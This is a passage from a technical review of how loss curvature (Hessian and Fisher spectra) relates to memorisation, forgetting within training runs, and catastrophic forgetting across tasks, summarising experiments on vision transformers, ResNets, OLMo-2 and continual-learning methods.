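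The independence assumption can blur the directions that matter for memorisation. Suppose a and g are both (1, 0) for one image and both (0, 1) for another. The exact Fisher matrix has two eigenvalues of ½ and two of zero. K-FAC gives four eigenvalues of ¼, including for directions that neither image uses. Ignoring curvature between layers introduces further error, which Granziol and Juarev found to be large in a small language model.

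### Removing low-curvature weights from a vision transformer

Merullo and colleagues edit a layer in four steps:

1. They run training data through the network and record a and g, drawing labels from the network's own predictions, to compute A and G.
2. They find the eigenvectors of both matrices and write W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. They rank the components by curvature, meaning the product of the eigenvalues of uᵢ and vⱼ, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
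4. They set the remaining components to zero and put W back together.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 8 and 2, and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four products are 72, 18, 8 and 2. To keep at least 75% of their total, the edit retains the components with products 72 and 18 and deletes the other two. This choice doesn't depend on the size of Cᵢⱼ, so the edit can delete a large component of W if that component lies in a flat direction.

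A vision transformer with 86 million weights was trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with random labels on 10% of the training images. Its validation accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 77.2% for the same network trained without random labels. The first and last of its 12 blocks were then edited, keeping 75% of the curvature. A comparison edit deleted the components of the weight matrix W with the smallest singular values, which depend on the weights but not on the loss.

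| | Gives the random label | Gives the true label | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Small singular values removed | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The first two columns cover the images with random labels. Without any retraining, the edited network gave most of them their true labels, so the original network had learned the general rule as well as the memorised exceptions. Editing by curvature worked better than editing by singular values, though both removed the random labels equally well. Merullo and colleagues needed known memorised examples to choose which blocks to edit, but not for the edit itself.

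The results only partly support the forgetting hypothesis, because memorised labels depend on flat directions but training had not erased them. After 300 epochs with weight decay, the network still gave the random label for 81.6% of these images. When Merullo and colleagues varied weight decay between 0.05 and 0.6, stronger decay usually separated memorised from clean data more sharply across the spectrum. This would fit with weight decay mainly removing what flat directions hold, but they measured how strongly the two kinds of data activate different directions, not how much the network had forgotten.

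### Exact Fisher matrices in a small classifier

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated this kind of test without K-FAC. They used ResNet-20 classifiers, which are small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of Gaussian noise with random labels, and another on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images given a wrong label. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy. Bernstein and colleagues then kept only the part of a layer's weights along its top k Fisher eigenvectors and measured accuracy for different values of k.

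In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, accuracy on real images, both training and test, was close to its maximum at about k = 45. With the same k, the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels, compared with 10% by guessing. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, so 45 directions are about a tenth of the total. The result therefore applies to a part of the network with far fewer dimensions than the bulk of the full spectrum.

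In the last layer, accuracy on training, test and noise images rose together, and almost all of it came from the top 5% of directions. This agrees with Chatterjee and Zielinski's measurements in AlexNet, where memorised noise images shared directions as much as real ones in the late layers. Neural collapse may explain this result, since it would leave the last layer with no information specific to individual noise images to store.

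### Which images go into the Fisher matrix

When some training labels are wrong, the result also depends on which images are used to compute the Fisher matrix. Bernstein and colleagues computed it once from correctly labelled images only and once from a sample of the whole training set. In the first layer, the top directions of both matrices separated correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, the separation was clear with the matrix from correctly labelled images, and the network recovered the true labels of many mislabelled images. The separation was much weaker with the matrix from the sample. When they combined all the layers, ignoring curvature between layers, only the matrix from correctly labelled images still separated the two groups.

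The labels themselves can't cause this, because the Fisher matrix uses only the network's predictions. Part of the reason may be that the network is less confident about labels it has memorised, since the least confident predictions contribute most to the matrix. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The matrix from the whole training set is the relevant one for the forgetting hypothesis, because the Hessian of the training loss includes every training image. Across all layers of this network, that matrix's large eigenvalues do not correspond only to what correctly labelled images have in common.

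Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many images contribute to each eigenvector. If cᵢ is the curvature of image i along the eigenvector and n is the number of images, the participation ratio is

(Σcᵢ)² / (nΣcᵢ²).

The ratio is 1 if four images contribute equally and ¼ if only one of them contributes. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the largest eigenvalues to the smallest. Real images dominated the top of the spectrum and noise images the bottom, as the averaging argument predicts. When some labels were wrong, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion across the whole spectrum. The first layer probably responds to a mislabelled photograph of a cat much as it does to other photographs of cats.

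Another test removed the directions of one image at a time, at most nine per image because there are ten classes. Noise images lost their labels more often than real images did, and mislabelled images reverted to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one. Removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images to 75.6% on average, while test accuracy on real images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images therefore shared some directions. Removing the directions of a mislabelled image left accuracy on the other mislabelled images almost unchanged, at 99.8%.

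The same method worked in only one part of a small transformer that Bernstein and colleagues trained to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in its input. During training, the network first became better at rules it had not seen, then worse as it memorised the rules in its training set. Restricting the fully connected part of the second of three blocks to its top Fisher directions recovered about half of the performance the network had lost on new rules. Doing the same to any other component made the network worse on both training rules and new ones.

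### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues built a linear model to show how such a repair can work. It has r informative features, which determine the true label, and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers with variance 1 that differ between examples and are unrelated to the label. The researchers flipped some training labels at random and fit the model by least squares. When the number of examples n is limited, the barcode features correlate by chance with the flipped labels, so the fit uses them to partly memorise the flips.

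Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

ΔR = σ² d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance that the flips add to the labels. For a single label of +1 or −1 that flips with probability 10%, σ² is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. With one informative feature and 500 barcode features, the deletion lowers the error by 0.36 when there are 1,002 examples and by 0.018 when there are 10,502. Memorisation therefore does less harm when there is more data.

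The Hessian of this model is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, so the variance of a feature sets the curvature along its weight. An informative feature stands out from the barcode features only if its variance is above

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With 1,002 examples the threshold is about 1.71, and with 10,502 it is about 1.22. An informative feature with a variance of 1.5 would therefore mix with the barcode features in the smaller dataset but not in the larger one, and removing the low-curvature directions in the smaller case would delete part of that feature. Bernstein and colleagues find that keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, and that removing some of the low-curvature directions, but not all, works best when more are wrong.

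The model differs from real classifiers in two ways. The formula requires more examples than weights, so the model can't fit every wrong label, but the ResNet-20 did. In the model, every example also uses every barcode direction, whereas the averaging argument assumes that each memorised image uses its own.

### Useful knowledge in flat directions

A small eigenvalue means that few examples depend on a direction, or that they depend on it only weakly, but the direction does not necessarily hold noise. Suppose ten photographs of a rare dog breed each have a curvature of 10 along the same direction. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that direction has an eigenvalue of 0.002, the same as a direction along which a single image has a curvature of 100. The participation ratio would be ten times higher for the dog direction, but neither measure could distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly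 labelled photograph that is the only one of its kind.

Merullo and colleagues saw what a model can lose this way when they edited OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They gave it the 64-token openings of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly. The edit lowered the rate of exact reproduction from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

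The edited model kept between 95% and 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, and it did almost as well as before on questions that came with the relevant text. Its scores fell to between 74% and 86% of the original when it had to recall facts from memory, and to between 66% and 74% in mathematics. In one word problem, it reasoned through every step exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises arithmetic or relies on narrow, precise mechanisms for it. They could not tell which, and they point out that flat directions may contain sophisticated structure as well as memorised text.

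Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most for common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the unedited model for one of the rarest kinds, the names of companies' chief executives.

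## What does a network forget within a single training run?

When researchers delete flat directions from a trained network, it loses memorised labels and rare facts, but the forgetting hypothesis requires SGD to delete such directions during training. Several studies have tracked what networks forget as they train, though nearly all measured predictions, not curvature.

### Images that a network learns and then gets wrong

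To count forgetting events, Toneva and colleagues checked each image only when it came up in a batch, because testing every image after every step would take too much computation. They compared each result with the image's previous one. This method misses cases where the network forgot and relearned an image between checks, so the counts are lower bounds.

Toneva et al. (2019) trained a network with five random seeds and found the images that it learned and never forgot in any run. They then left out the least-forgotten images and trained again from scratch. Their datasets included permuted MNIST, which is MNIST with the pixels of every digit shuffled in the same way.

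| Dataset | Never forgotten | Could be left out without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

Networks trained from different random seeds forgot much the same images, and the number of times each image was forgotten had an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds. When Toneva and colleagues replaced SGD's steps with random ones, made by shuffling real gradients, no image was forgotten more than twice and most were never forgotten.

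They also gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The images the network forgot most often were mislabelled, and it either forgot each mislabelled image at least once or never learned it. It forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels. The hypothesis predicts this, since nothing in the other images supports a wrong label.

But many of the forgotten images were useful. When Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, test accuracy generally fell more if the network had often forgotten those images. The trend reversed only for the most-forgotten images, some of which may have been outliers or mislabelled. A network that permanently forgot everything it tends to forget during training would do worse on new images.

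The network can relearn a forgotten image when it returns in the next epoch. That interval is probably too short for the flattest directions to cause the forgetting. With batches of 128, a CIFAR-10 image returns every 391 steps. Suppose the network stores the image's label along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0002, the learning rate is 0.1, and momentum of 0.9 makes the steps effectively ten times longer. Even if the other images pulled the weights back along that direction, they would undo only about 7% of the change in 391 steps. Yet Toneva and colleagues found that the network tended to misclassify often-forgotten images by a wide margin. Steps along steeper directions, which many images share, are a more likely cause.

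### Wrong labels fade faster than rare images

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, studied what happens when a network stops training on some of its images. They split a dataset in half, trained a network on the first half until it classified every image correctly, and then continued training on only the second half. For each image in the first half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never classified it correctly again.

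When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, a ResNet-9 forgot the mislabelled images quickly and never forgot many of the correctly labelled ones. It forgot a randomly chosen mislabelled image sooner than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Measures based only on the first half of training, such as when the network first learned an image, ranked such pairs correctly between 58% and 90% of the time. The sentences that a language model trained on film reviews forgot earliest included "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which is labelled negative in the dataset.

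To test rare images, Maini and colleagues grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The size of a subclass had little to do with how soon the network forgot its images, which counts against the hypothesis that training forgets whatever only a few examples need. Rare images probably behaved differently from mislabelled ones because the second half contains many correctly labelled images similar to a mislabelled one, which push the network toward the right answer, but nothing that contradicts a rare image. In the linear model that Maini and colleagues analysed, the network does forget rare examples eventually, but only after much longer training.

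Eigenvalues can't capture this difference, since mislabelled and rare images can produce the same small curvature.

### How long a trace of an example lasts

A network that misclassifies an image may still contain traces of having trained on it. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures forgetting with privacy attacks, which are attempts to find out what a model trained on. It counts an example as forgotten k steps after the model last trained on it if an attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate.

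For image classifiers they used membership inference, which guesses from the loss on an image whether the network trained on it. For speech and language models, they planted random phrases, called canaries, in the training data and measured

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one),

where the canary with the lowest loss has rank 1. With 1,024 possible canaries, a planted one that ranks first has an exposure of 10. One that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1, which is about what chance would give.

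| Model and data | Planted examples | How they faded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | One batch, repeated ten times at epoch 50 | About 65% of the attack's positive guesses were right after ten epochs (50,000 steps) |
| Speech recogniser, LibriSpeech | Spoken phrases, 20 copies each, removed after 50,000 steps | Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps and to about 2 in another 40,000 |
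| Language model with 110 million weights, web text | Random tokens, 1 to 100 copies each | Exposure fell to chance within 10,000 steps |

On ImageNet, the attack worked better 20,000 steps after the network had seen images ten times than 200 steps after it had seen images once. Traces of hard images also lasted longer than traces of easy ones. This may not conflict with Toneva and colleagues' finding that networks forget unusual images most often, because the two groups measured different things. In the ImageNet test, the attack's positive guesses were still right 70% of the time after about 20,000 steps, even though accuracy on the planted images had stopped falling by then, as if the network had completely forgotten them.

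Jagielski and colleagues attribute the fading to randomness in training. An attacker who knows the training set and the order of the batches can rerun training with and without an example and check which result matches the model. On FashionMNIST, this still worked 97% of the time 95 epochs after the model had been trained on the example. The example therefore still affected the weights, but an attacker who didn't know the batch order could no longer distinguish its effect from those of other examples.

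"Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples" proves that SGD gradually forgets early data when it estimates the average of random data points. Each step moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward a new point, so the first point's influence shrinks but never reaches zero, and the randomness of later points hides what remains. The paper's bound on how well anyone can detect the first point falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, and it is higher for outliers. The loss in this problem curves equally in every direction, so the proof doesn't cover flat directions. The paper also constructs a clustering problem in which a single outlier determines which of two solutions the algorithm reaches, and later data never change the outcome.

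The learning rate affects forgetting mainly when it changes. Networks forgot ImageNet images planted just before a tenfold cut much more slowly, because later steps were ten times smaller. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect in language models trained on ten subsets of data in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate, membership inference attacks worked better on later subsets, but this trend disappeared with cosine decay. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) also finds that examples seen earlier in training are harder to detect.

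These results fit poorly with the idea that each memorised example has its own flat directions. If it did, training on other examples would not move the weights along those directions, and the trace would remain after the example left the training data unless weight decay removed it. Planted examples faded within thousands of steps, so they may share directions with other examples, or changes elsewhere in the network may make the stored weights useless. Jagielski and colleagues did not measure curvature, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

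### Forgetting the starting weights

A network can also forget its initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights multiplied by 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, every scale gave at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, in percentage points, for several training methods.

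| Method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With batches of 128, the spread was 4.7 points for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser. Training with SGD at the lowest learning rate for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the spread. A standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly altered images, removed it and gave 94.2% test accuracy.

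Das and colleagues explain the differences with a separate "clock" for each way of forgetting. For SGD's noise, the clock is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. For weight decay, it is the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates, and for Adam, it is just the sum of the learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the SGD clock reaches only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the weight decay clock reaches 0.94 and a spread of 17.4 points remains. Raising the weight decay to 0.005 brings the clock to 4.7 and reduces the spread to less than one point.

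The earlier example with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how this kind of memory relates to the Hessian. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent never changes a² − b², so the starting point determines where on the flat curve ab = 1 the weights stop. Positive weights that start with a² − b² = 3.75 end at a = 2, b = ½, and positive weights that start equal end at a = b = 1. Weight decay erases this memory by pulling the weights toward a = b = 1. As they move there from a = 2, b = ½, the non-zero eigenvalue falls from 4.25 to 2, but the other eigenvalue is zero at both ends. The forgetting therefore happens along a flat direction that already existed.

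In the ResNet, however, different starting scales led to different predictions on new images. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. With it, making the weights 25 times larger makes the Hessian eigenvalues 625 times smaller, so SGD acts as if its learning rate were 625 times lower. Das and colleagues tracked the size of the weights but not the Hessian. Under SGD with a low learning rate, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, whereas Adam and its variants brought the weights toward a common size.

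This forgetting improves generalisation, as the hypothesis claims, but the networks forget a property of their random starting weights. They still fit nearly all their training images, so the experiment doesn't show that SGD discards memorised details.

### Measuring forgetting and curvature together

The link between forgetting and low curvature during training is therefore an inference from two kinds of experiment. Toneva et al., Maini et al. and Jagielski et al. showed that networks forget particular examples, and Bernstein et al. showed that some memorised content depends on low-curvature directions in a finished network. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would identify the directions a network uses to fit a mislabelled image, then check whether the weights move back along them when the network forgets the image.

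Vani, Tung and colleagues (2024) measured both forgetting and curvature in *Forget Sharpness*, but they meant something different by forgetting. They studied sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method intended to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They argue that the uphill move makes the network briefly forget misleading shortcuts, such as using grass to recognise a cow, so the gradient reinforces more general features.

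To test this, they trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of uphill move, each computed on batches of ten different sizes. Every 25 epochs, they estimated how much information the network's predictions contained about an image beyond its class, before and after the move, and used the drop as their measure of forgetting. The estimate requires turning each predicted probability into 0 or 1 at some threshold. At some thresholds, the drop correlated more strongly with final test accuracy than sharpness did. Since they tried many thresholds, this is weaker evidence than a correlation at one threshold chosen in advance.

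They also designed an uphill move that avoids strengthening the network's existing bias toward some wrong classes over others and can push its predictions toward equal probabilities. The table compares it with ordinary training and standard SAM on ImageNet. ViT-S/16 and ViT-S/32 are vision transformers that divide images into smaller and larger patches, respectively.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Sharpness |
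|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 74.30% | 59.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | Standard SAM | 78.73% | 2.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM with the new move | 80.30% | 17.1 |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 69.29% | 165.6 |
| ViT-S/32 | Standard SAM | 72.77% | 14.9 |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM with the new move | 74.49% | 3.9 |

For ViT-S/16, the most accurate network was about seven times sharper than the one trained with standard SAM, so a lower largest eigenvalue can't explain the improvement. In Vani and colleagues' account, the forgetting happens within a single step and concerns shortcuts, not individual training images. They measured only the largest eigenvalue, so their results give no information about the bulk of the spectrum. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) lists their account as one of several competing explanations of why SAM works.

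*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) also examine curvature and forgetting together, but the forgetting occurs when a network moves on to new data or a new task.

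## What does the Hessian say about forgetting an earlier task?

We can use task A's Hessian to estimate how much a network forgets about that task when it later trains on task B. The estimate depends mainly on the large eigenvalues, whereas the hypothesis about forgetting within a run concerns the small ones.

### The cost of moving away from task A

Write w_A for the weights after task A, w_B for the weights after task B, and Δ for the difference. Forgetting is the rise in task A's loss between the two. If training on A ended near a minimum, the gradient of that loss is close to zero at w_A, and the second-order expansion leaves

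L_A(w_B) − L_A(w_A) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λmax ‖Δ‖²,

where H is task A's Hessian at w_A and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive this bound. Forgetting reaches it only if Δ points along the steepest eigenvector.

Suppose task A has the loss from the two-weight example and its training ended at a = b = 0. Moving the weights a distance of 1 then raises A's loss by 5 along a and by 0.005 along b, although the bound is 5 for both. A large bulk of small eigenvalues should therefore leave plenty of room to learn task B without harming A.

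But training on task B does not favour the directions in which task A's loss is flat. Suppose task B only requires a + b = 1, with loss ½(a + b − 1)². The weights a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy it and raise task A's loss by only 0.005. But the gradient of B's loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes both equally and stops at a = b = ½, which raises task A's loss by 1.25.

In a network with n weights, a move of length 1 in a random direction raises the loss on task A by tr(H)/(2n) on average, where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. With 11 million weights, ten eigenvalues of 10 and the rest at zero, the average increase is about 0.0000045, compared with 5 along one of the steepest directions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the weight change Δ might behave like a random vector relative to A's eigenvectors. In that case the whole spectrum would matter more than λmax,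 and more small eigenvalues would mean less forgetting.

The formula describes an average loss, so it can hide what happens to a single image. It is also only a local approximation. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, tested the approximation on a small fully connected network that learned five rotated versions of MNIST in turn. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the weights moved about 1.2, the loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.30, and the second-order expansion was off by 0.15. With a rate of 0.01, the weights moved about 8.2, the loss rose by 2.26, and the expansion was off by 1.55.

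Lanzillotta and colleagues also moved the weights of trained networks along the Hessian's leading eigenvectors and along random directions. The loss rose more steeply along the eigenvectors only within a certain distance of the minimum, and that distance grew with network size.

### Why training on task B disturbs the steep directions

If Δ behaved like a random vector, forgetting would be negligible. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of Δ in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (an image classifier built from fully connected layers) on the first two tasks. They then ran the Lanczos method on the first task's Hessian, starting from the second task's update, to get a histogram of the share of the update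 in each part of the spectrum.

Nearly 10% of the update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. A random vector would have about 0.06% there. To express this as one number, Peng and colleagues define

alignment = n ΔᵀHΔ / (tr(H) ‖Δ‖²),

which is 1 for a random direction. In their networks it was around 1,000, and forgetting grows in proportion to it. In the example with 11 million weights, a move of length 10 would cost about 0.45 instead of 0.00045.

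Similar data cannot fully explain this. The alignment was still there when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging film reviews, and when the second task was MNIST with its inputs randomly rotated. In linear networks it also increased with depth, even though the data stayed the same. Peng and colleagues conclude that the weights themselves carry the link from one task to the next:

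1. Weight decay during task A leaves each weight matrix with a few large singular values and the rest near zero, which makes it approximately low-rank.
2. Task B's gradient for one layer is B's error multiplied by the matrices of the other layers. Those matrices pass on only a few directions, so the gradient lies mostly in them.
3. Task A's curvature for the same layer depends on how far a change in that layer moves the outputs, and the change reaches the outputs through the same matrices. The steep directions therefore lie in the same small space.

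A two-layer linear network with two units per layer shows the effect. Suppose that after task A the second layer scales the first hidden unit by 1 and the second by 0.1, and that the inputs vary equally in every direction. With squared error, task A's curvature is 1 for weights into the first hidden unit and 0.01 for weights into the second. If task B's error is the same on both output units, its gradient is ten times larger for the first set of weights than for the second. About 99% of the gradient's squared length then lies along the high-curvature weights, which are only half of the first-layer weights.

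For linear networks with L ≥ 2 layers and equally varying inputs, Peng and colleagues prove a lower bound on alignment that is inversely proportional to an effective rank of task A's input-output relationship. With 784 inputs, four layers and a rank of 10, alignment is at least about 157. With a single layer, there are no further layers between the weights and the output, and the effect disappears. Results were consistent with the theory in experiments on MNIST that reduced the number of distinct labels to lower the rank.

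The proof covers only the first step of training on task B, and it assumes that B's data are a random rotation of task A's. Peng and colleagues leave open how alignment arises in non-linear networks, and they note that higher-order terms also contribute to forgetting. Within a single run, weight decay is the simplest way to erase what is stored in flat directions. In their account, however, it contributes to forgetting, because it concentrates task A's knowledge in a few directions, and training on B then changes those directions most.

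### Keeping task B out of the steep directions

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to task B's loss:

(c/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)².

Here c sets the penalty's strength, and Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of task A's Fisher matrix for weight i. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, so the penalty estimates ½ΔᵀHΔ but ignores interactions between weights.

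That simplification can make EWC much too restrictive. In the rotated version of the two-weight example, where the steep direction raises both weights equally, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 5.005. With c = 1, EWC then adds a penalty of about 2.5 for a move of length 1 along the flat direction, although that move raises task A's loss by only 0.005. The penalty therefore discourages changes that task B could safely make.

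Other methods project the updates instead. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and keeps every new update perpendicular to them. Gradient projection memory stores the activations entering each layer and allows only weight changes that leave the layer's response to them unchanged. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that both are versions of one condition,

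Δᵀ(H₁ + H₂ + … )Δ = 0,

where the sum runs over the Hessians of all earlier tasks. If each task ends near a minimum and the weights stay close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, an update that meets this condition causes no forgetting. The rank of the summed Hessian is then a rough count of the dimensions already in use.

For gradient projection memory, the argument leaves out curvature between layers, which can be large, but it does not require the weights to stay near the old minimum if the network uses ReLUs. Results on rotated MNIST matched the theory. At a learning rate of 0.01, orthogonal gradient descent and direct projection away from the Hessian's eigenvectors forgot about as much as plain SGD, while gradient projection memory forgot little. At 0.00001, the three projection methods performed equally well.

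For larger networks, Lanzillotta and colleagues removed only the top 10 or 20 eigenvectors of each earlier task from every update. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points.

| Network | Data | Plain SGD | 10 eigenvectors removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 29 | 22 | 16 |
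| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 25 | 16 | 11 |

Forgetting fell in every row, although results varied widely, with standard deviations of 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-100. Blocking so few of the millions of directions could hardly help this much unless the steepest ones caused much of the forgetting.

Existing projection methods lowered the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100 in experiments by Peng and colleagues. Some alignment remains because these methods restrict a layer's update using only the activations that enter the layer, while the gradients that flow back into it also confine the update to a few directions. Peng and colleagues therefore used the gradients for projection too. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with one projection method and a regulariser that keeps the weight matrices from becoming low-rank, this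 cut the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 8.4 to 1.4 points. Final accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.6%, and accuracy on each task just after learning it fell by less than two points.

### A student experiment that points the other way

Bulk-only training, which removes the part of each step that lies along the top eigenvectors, works about as well as ordinary SGD on a single task. *Does Catastrophic Forgetting Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Schlegel, 2026) reports a course project at ETH Zurich that applied bulk-only and top-only training to sequences of tasks. The networks were small, one with two hidden layers of 100 units and one with two convolutional layers, and they trained for only five epochs per task. The table gives average test accuracy after the last task and, in brackets, the average drop in percentage points from each task's best accuracy.

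| Method | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 96.6% (0) | 79.5% (0) | 46.6% (0) |
| Ordinary SGD | 64.1% (31.3) | 76.2% (0.6) | 23.9% (1.3) |
| Bulk-only SGD | 62.1% (33.5) | 76.2% (0.5) | 24.2% (1.5) |
| Top-only SGD | 45.7% (8.0) | 71.6% (1.2) | 21.8% (0.3) |

Schlegel concludes that forgetting on permuted MNIST seems to happen in the bulk, because it persisted when SGD updates excluded the top directions and shrank when they excluded the bulk. But SGD restricted to the top directions also learned much less, so it may have forgotten less because the network hardly changed. On the CIFAR tasks, forgetting was too small to separate the methods.

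Schlegel's project also blocked different directions from Lanzillotta and colleagues, who removed the eigenvectors of earlier tasks. It removed the top eigenvectors at the network's current weights. On permuted MNIST, these changed almost completely at each switch of task, so avoiding the current ones would do little to prevent movement along the old ones. This probably explains why bulk-only SGD forgot as much as ordinary SGD.

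Schlegel also makes an error in summarising earlier work. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient lies mostly along the top eigenvectors, but Schlegel reports that they found it almost entirely in the bulk.

### Flatter minima and shorter moves

The bound ½λmax‖Δ‖² suggests that finishing task A in a flatter region of the loss and moving the weights less during task B would both reduce forgetting, without storing anything about old tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to do both with ordinary training choices. Their "stable" recipe used dropout, small batches, and a high initial learning rate that decayed from one task to the next, while their "plastic" recipe used none of these.

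On two permuted-MNIST tasks, the forgetting score for the first task was 1.61 when both tasks used the stable recipe and 19.37 when neither did. It was 4.77 when only the first task used the recipe and 12.45 when only the second did. The recipe therefore mattered more for the first task, as one would expect if the curvature at the end of that task were the main factor.

They then compared the stable recipe with other methods on sequences of 20 tasks. The table gives final average accuracy and, in brackets, the average drop in percentage points from each task's best accuracy. Replay means training again on a few stored examples, here one per class per task.

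| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic SGD | 44.4% (53) | 46.3% (52) | 40.4% (31) |
| EWC | 70.7% (23) | 48.5% (48) | 42.7% (28) |
| Replay | 72.4% (16) | 69.2% (21) | 46.9% (21) |
| Stable SGD | 80.1% (9) | 70.8% (10) | 59.9% (8) |
| All tasks together | 86.5% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

In shorter experiments with five MNIST tasks, the stable networks had much smaller leading eigenvalues, but their weights also stayed closer to where each task had left them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of flatness from the effect of distance. A high learning rate on the first task favours a flatter minimum, but a high rate on a later task moves the weights further from it.

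Mirzadeh and colleagues left weight decay out of their training recipe. They argue that, with batch normalisation, it acts like a rising learning rate and lengthens Δ. They also cite an earlier survey in which weight decay increased forgetting. This result would fit Peng and colleagues' account, in which weight decay makes the weights low-rank, but the survey did not test that explanation.

### Too little curvature to learn the next task

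After many tasks, a network can also lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) links this to the Hessian's bulk. In a network trained with ordinary backpropagation on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, the Hessian had a broad bulk of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, most of the bulk had collapsed to zero, leaving a few isolated eigenvalues.

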